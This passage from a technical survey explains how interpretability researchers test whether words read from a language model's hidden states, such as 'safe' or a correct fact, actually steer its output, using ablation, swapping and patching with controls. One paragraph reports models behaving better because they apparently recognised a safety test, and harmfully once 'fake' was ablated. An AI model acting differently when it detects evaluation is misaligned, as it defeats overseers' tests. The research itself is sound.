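The control shows that the network probe can memorize almost any labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Without the control, the two probes seem equally good.

A probe for yes-or-no judgements needs a different control. If every prompt had its own random label, a probe could learn nothing that applied to new prompts and would score about 50%, so the random labels have to follow something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the position of a hidden state in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether the state leads to the right answer when inserted into another run, which happens more often for early states. One control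 gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the shuffled control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position. For the tool benchmark, a researcher could give each kind of task a random label to see how easily a probe identifies the kind.

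*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks, arguing that random word labels create a trivial task that is unlike natural language and best solved by pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Selectivity also cannot show that a probe is relying on a correlate that the hidden state encodes. A probe that responds to large numbers would pass a control task with random labels and still not measure the model's judgement. A restricted readout can follow the same correlate. Useful test cases for either method are those where the correlate does not match the label, such as a trillion multiplied by ten, which has large numbers but needs no calculator.

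## Interventions that test whether the model uses what is read

A word can score highly at an intermediate layer without affecting what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues give an example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They showed Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages and asked it to name the passage's language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether it switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all four kinds of task.

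The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states of the question. The model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

The readings alone could not have shown which tasks used the word. The same problem arises when reading a judgement. If "unsafe" outranks "safe" at layer 20, later layers may use that difference, or they may produce the answer from other parts of the hidden state. To find out which, researchers change the hidden state and rerun the layers above it.

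### Ablation, swapping and patching

Ablation removes a word's direction from the hidden state. With the J-lens, the direction for token t at layer ℓ is v = J_ℓᵀ u_t, and v̂ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The projection formula is

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

The dot product h · v̂ measures how far h extends along v̂, and subtracting (h · v̂)v̂ removes that component. For example, if h = (2, 1) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2 and the new state is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v̂. To ablate a yes-or-no margin, researchers use the difference between the two words' directions. Later layers can restore the removed component, so researchers usually repeat the removal at several layers.

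Swapping replaces one word with another. Gurnee and colleagues put the two words' directions into a matrix V with two columns and compute

c = V⁺h, then h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to h, and σ swaps those amounts. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new state contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of h at right angles to both directions stays the same.

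Patching copies the whole hidden state at one position and layer from a run on another prompt. Researchers often report the effect as recovery, the share of the gap between the two runs that the copy closes:

R = (m_patched − m_original) / (m_source − m_original)

If the margin is −2 in the original run, +2 in the source run and +1 after patching, the recovery is 0.75. Patching shows that something in the copied state matters. Ablation and swapping are more specific because they change only one or two directions.

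Any disturbance might change an answer, so these experiments need controls. Removing a random direction tests whether any small change would have the same effect, and removing an unrelated token's direction tests whether removing any word's direction would. The control should move the hidden state about as far as the real intervention does. Giving the random direction the same length as the word's direction does not ensure this, because ablation removes only the hidden state's component along the direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that component is typically 1/64 of the state's length for a random direction, and it can be much larger for a word that the state strongly represents.

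### False premises in Minerva-7B

To test how Minerva handles false premises, Davide and Collovà combined 25 facts with five ways of introducing a falsehood, which gave 125 Italian prompts. They also wrote 20 prompts with true premises, and the model answered all of them correctly. Their counts exclude a further 15 items whose key words span several tokens.

The model gave a wrong answer to 29 of the 125 prompts. The true word counted as readable if the J-lens ranked it among the top ten tokens at any layer from 19 to 29.

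| How the prompt introduces the falsehood | Wrong answers out of 25 | Wrong answers with the true word readable |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposes it | 18 | 18 |
| Cites a fabricated source | 3 | 1 |
| Appeals to consensus | 4 | 2 |
| States a false premise | 3 | 3 |
| Asks a leading question | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 25 |

One presupposing prompt is a question about the population of London, capital of France, whereas the other framings are questions about the fact itself. Davide and Collovà describe the five framings as differing only in how they assert the falsehood, but this difference in the question may explain part of the difference in error rates.

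The figure of 25 also depends on the cut-off. The true word reached the top five on 20 prompts and first place on only 5. It may have ranked highly in some cases because the prompt evoked it, as "capital of France" evokes "Paris". Davide and Collovà give no false-positive rate for the lens, so the reading alone is weak evidence that the model had noticed the error.

#### Removing the false word

For the 25 prompts with a readable true word, the intervention removed the false word's direction at every position in layers 19 to 29 while the model wrote a new answer. The intervention was then repeated with three other directions.

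| Direction removed | Answers corrected out of 25 | Answers whose text changed |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 | 22 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| True word | 0 | 12 |

Removing the false word also partly corrected 5 answers, left 6 as wrong as before, and made 3 worse. In those 3 cases, the model stopped answering a question it had previously answered wrongly but informatively.

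Two people judged the answers given after the false word's direction or the random direction was removed, without knowing which it was. In the false-word cases, they initially agreed 84% of the time on whether the answer was corrected. One counted 13 corrections and the other 11, and they settled on 11. For the other two directions, an automatic search for the true word found no corrections.

If the false-word and random directions were equally effective, a split of 11 to 0 would have a probability of about 0.001. That calculation treats the prompts as independent, but 18 of the 25 presuppose a falsehood, and four of the corrections concern the same fact, that the kidneys, not the liver, filter blood. The 25 prompts cover 20 facts, and the corrections cover 8 of them. Counted by fact, the split is 8 to 0, which would have a probability of 0.008 under the same assumption. The effect is unlikely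 to be chance, but most of the evidence concerns presupposed falsehoods in one model.

The controls are weaker than they look. The random and unrelated directions changed few answers, so they may have disturbed the model much less than the false word's direction did. Davide and Collovà point to the true word's direction as a disturbance of comparable size, though removing it changed 12 answers, compared with 22 for the false word's. It is also a poor control because removing the direction for "Paris" makes it harder for the model to write "Paris". In their own check on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, removing the true word's direction eliminated the word from 99 answers, while removing a random direction eliminated it from 3. One answer became "The Divine Comedy was written by an Italian author named Italian". A better control would remove an irrelevant direction and scale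 the change to the same size as the false word's.

#### Comparison with the logit lens and a probe

With the same layers and cut-off, the plain logit lens found the true word in 21 of the 29 wrong answers, and the J-lens found it in 25. The four words that only the J-lens found ranked 8th or 9th under that lens and between 17th and 21st under the logit lens. A cut-off of 25 tokens would have removed the difference, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.125).

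The choice of lens made almost no difference to the intervention's results. The true word appeared in 12 of the 25 new answers when Davide and Collovà removed the false word's row of the unembedding matrix, and in 13 when they removed its J-lens direction. A researcher who only wants to suppress a word in these layers doesn't need to fit a J-lens.

They also trained a linear probe to recognize false premises, using 640 prompts about 64 other facts. They paired each false premise with a true one that differed only in the name. The probe's accuracy peaked at 77% at layer 10 and fell to about 61% in layers 19 to 29.

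| Method | Detections among 29 wrong answers | False positives on 20 true premises |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens, layers 19 to 29 | 25 | Not reported |
| Logit lens, layers 19 to 29 | 21 | Not reported |
| Probe, layer 28 | 14 | 5 |
| Probe, layer 10 | 18 | 4 |

The detection rates are hard to compare because the lenses have no false-positive rate, and a looser cut-off would raise any method's detections.

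Removing the probe's direction in layers 19 to 29 corrected none of the 25 answers and changed the text of only three. Davide and Collovà conclude that information can be linearly decodable without controlling what the model writes. Their result is compatible with that conclusion but tests it weakly. They did not remove the direction at layer 10, where the probe works best. The probe also distinguishes false premises from true ones, so its direction does not specify the right or wrong answer. Removing it might make the model less able to recognize a false premise, which would not help the model correct it. Pushing the state further towards "false premise" would be more informative.

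### Swapping a concept inside the model's reasoning

An ablated word often appears in the answer, so removing it may affect the output directly. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by replacing a word that the answer does not contain. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in intermediate layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

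Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap with 50 factual questions that require an intermediate step. The answer that matched the new concept became the model's first choice in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would insert a new answer directly. To check this, they compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model appears to compute the answer from the concept.

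Another experiment tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. The researchers averaged hidden states from many prompts that imply the same concept, then split the average into a combination of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part explained only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, but this fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from later layers turning it back into J-lens directions.

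Another example involves a decision. The prompt contains a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last outcome made the model happy or sad. The model then has to choose again. After a happy outcome, the J-lens shows words such as "repeat" and the model chooses A. After a sad one, it shows "switch" and the model chooses B. Exchanging these words' directions between the two cases reverses both choices. This is stronger evidence that the model uses a judgement than a change from "yes" to "no" would be, because the swapped words are different from the possible answers, A and B.

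Gurnee and colleagues also removed many words at once. At each position, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions over a range of layers, but spared any token already among the model's ten likeliest outputs, so that the removal would affect reasoning more than wording. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In safety tests, removing words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes led to harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent. In those cases, the model had apparently held back because it recognised the test, though it had not said so.

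### Swaps work only in some layers

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) edited one token position at one layer at a time in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. On questions about capitals, they replaced one country with another at the country's token, for example France with Japan, and checked whether the model answered "Tokyo". The table gives the success rate at each direction's best layer. The upper limit is the success rate when the entire hidden state is copied from a prompt that names the new country or word.

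| Task | J-lens swap | Random change of the same size | Copying the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to opposite | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

The random change is the same size as the swap, a match the Minerva controls lacked. This control shows that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

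The swaps stopped working after layer 21 or 22. By then, information from the country's token had already moved to later positions, so changing that token no longer affected the answer. Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff. Swaps also failed in layers before the J-lens could read the words at their own tokens. For "undue" and "rural", the swap therefore worked only in layers 18 to 20, where it changed the opposite from "due" to "urban". For "comfortable", the J-lens did not rank the word in its top five until layer 23, after the handoff, so the swap failed at every layer.

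The failures on opposites and translation do not mean that the model ignores the word, since copying the whole state usually succeeded. The J-lens direction is an average over contexts, and Zahedi and colleagues found that it was worse at reading words with many meanings. "Safe" and "right" also have several meanings, so a failed swap of such words would be weak evidence that the model does not use them.

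The position of an edit matters as much as its layer. In a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the J-lens can read "Texas" at "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last token from layer 23. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Such swaps produced the new capital in 92% of 40 pairs of American cities at layer 21 and in 98% of pairs from other countries at layer 18. Swaps at the last token did so in at most 8% of the American pairs and 22% of the others. In the Dallas example, the swap at the last token changed the answer to "California", but the model no longer used the state to work out a capital.

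Zahedi and colleagues took a word's unembedding row, which is the logit lens's direction for that word, scaled it to the length of the last token's hidden state, and added it to that state. From layer 6 to 8 onward, depending on the task, this made the word the model's first choice for at least 90% of items. The J-lens direction did so only from layers 22 to 30. But when they swapped countries at the countries' own tokens at layer 20, the logit lens's directions succeeded in only 2% of cases. An unembedding row is thus good for controlling the model's output at a position, while a J-lens direction is better for changing what later positions use.

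### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

The same information can be readable in two versions of a model but affect the answer in only one. *Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, compares the base version of Gemma-3-4B with the version trained to follow instructions. It uses sympathetic and critical retellings of 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. For each retelling, it measures the final-layer margin between "Yes" and "No" on whether the actions were justified. The framing effect is the sympathetic margin minus the critical one.

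| Measure | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean framing effect (95% interval) | +0.04 (−0.09 to 0.16) | +12.18 (9.5 to 14.8) |
| Events with a positive effect | 51% | 83% |
| Best probe accuracy for the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Highest cosine between framing and Yes–No directions | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The cosine measures how closely the average difference between the sympathetic and critical hidden states aligns with the "Yes" row minus the "No" row of the unembedding matrix. A value of 1 would mean that the two directions are the same. The cosine between two random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude.

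The probe identifies the framing in both models, but the framing changes the margin only in the instruction-tuned one. This fits the title's claim that the base model represents the framing without using it. However, the paper reports patching and ablation only for the instruction-tuned model, and the base model may not have treated the text as a question to answer with "Yes" or "No". The paper also warns that an ordinary way of loading Gemma-3 can leave the output matrix random, which makes the cosines look like noise at every layer. The experiments used a different loader to avoid this, but a few simple yes-or-no questions would have shown whether the base model's margin responds to anything.

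When the sympathetic and critical accounts of 10 events were matched for length, style and emotional vocabulary, the effect in the instruction-tuned model was still +10.78, and it was positive for all 10. Replacing all names in 40 events reduced the effect from +8.96 to +6.19, so familiarity with the stories may explain part of it but not all. The accounts can also differ in content, so a different verdict may be a reasonable response to different information. For example, one sympathetic account of a mass killing explains the killer's motives, while the critical account follows a child who dies in it.

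#### What a Yes–No readout misses

In the instruction-tuned model, copying the last token's hidden state at layer 20 from the critical version into the sympathetic one recovered 89% of the difference in the margin. Copying in the other direction recovered 52%. Both figures come from the 83 events whose framing effect was large enough to measure reliably. At that layer, the logit lens still shows almost no difference between the framings.

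*Decoded but Unused* helps explain this with an ablation that removes either the Yes–No direction or four directions orthogonal to it that capture the framing. The table shows how much each removal reduces the framing effect.

| Layer | Yes–No direction | Four framing directions | Largest effect of 20 random sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 82% | 23% |
| 25 | 65% | 82% | 5% |
| 28 | 81% | 52% | 29% |

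At layer 20, most of the framing's influence lies in directions that a Yes–No readout cannot detect. By layer 28, more of it lies along the Yes–No direction. The framing directions come from the same 100 events, so the 82% may be somewhat too high for new events.

### Safety verdicts about images and text

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena et al., 2026) tests whether a model's verdict and the correct answer can be told apart inside three vision-language models. The models judged an image and a question that are each harmless alone but may be unsafe together, answering "Yes" for safe or "No" for unsafe. In 57 pairs, one word of the question changes, as in plugging in "my computer" or "my finger". In another 60, only the image changes, for example from a green traffic light to a red one.

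The researchers patched hidden states between the two versions of each pair that a model had classified correctly. Patching the states at the changed word or image region affected the verdict in early layers, but in later layers only patching the last token's state had a large effect. They defined the handoff layer as the first layer where copying the last token's state from the safe run recovers, on average, more than half of the difference.

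They also built a direction from the last token's states by averaging the difference between safe and unsafe versions over all the other pairs. Like a probe, this direction is a classifier based on dataset labels and does not come from the rows for "Yes" and "No", so the results support reading a verdict from the hidden state but do not directly validate a restricted vocabulary. The table shows how well each state's position along this direction predicts the model's verdict on the image pairs, with layers numbered from 0.

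| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total layers | 64 | 28 | 48 |
| First layer with an AUC above 0.9 | 40 | 18 | 20 |
| Handoff layer | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| AUC for the verdict at the handoff | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| Median AUC of 50 random directions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 97.5th percentile of random directions | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| AUC for the dataset label at the last layer | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

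In the first third of the layers, the AUC for the verdict was only 0.44 to 0.68. The verdict is clearly more readable along the chosen direction than along random directions, even though the random directions were scored with whichever sign worked better.

Although the direction comes from the labels, it predicts the verdict better than it predicts the labels. On the text pairs, the AUC for the verdict at the handoff was 0.98 to 1.00, but the AUC for the label levelled off at 0.84 to 0.94. The readout reproduces many of the models' mistakes, so a safety monitor based on it would often report "safe" when the model had overlooked a danger.

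Adding the direction to the last token's state in later layers also moved the verdict towards "Yes", and subtracting it moved the verdict towards "No". The effects were close to those of patching, although the direction came from other examples. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used random directions as a baseline for the readout but not for this intervention. "Yes" meant safe in every prompt, so the direction could represent safety, the answer word, or both.

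### Changing a word or changing a judgement

A successful intervention shows that the changed direction can affect the output, but not what the direction represents. Minerva's corrections could occur without the model having judged the premise false. If it can no longer easily write "London", it may write "Paris" instead because that is the city most closely associated with "capital of France". The success of the plain unembedding rows makes this explanation more plausible, because in *MicroLens* those rows mainly controlled the word written at a position, and the Minerva intervention covered every position, including those where the model was writing its answer.

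A successful intervention also does not show that the direction is the only route to the answer. Patching can shift a verdict even if the model normally relies on several copies of the information. An ablation may have little or no effect because other copies survive, as may have happened with Liga and colleagues' moral-word directions. An intervention can also fail because the researcher chose a layer after the handoff, or because the lens does not give a good direction for the word.

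Reversing the question can separate a reading's content from a preference for "yes", and it can also show which of the two an intervention changed. Suppose the margin of "yes" over "no" is +2 on "Is it safe?" and −2 on "Is it harmful?". An intervention that makes the model judge the thing unsafe might change these margins to −1 and +1, flipping both answers. One that only favours "no" by 3 would change them to −1 and −5. Both interventions change the answer to "Is it safe?" from "yes" to "no", so only the answer to "Is it harmful?" distinguishes them.
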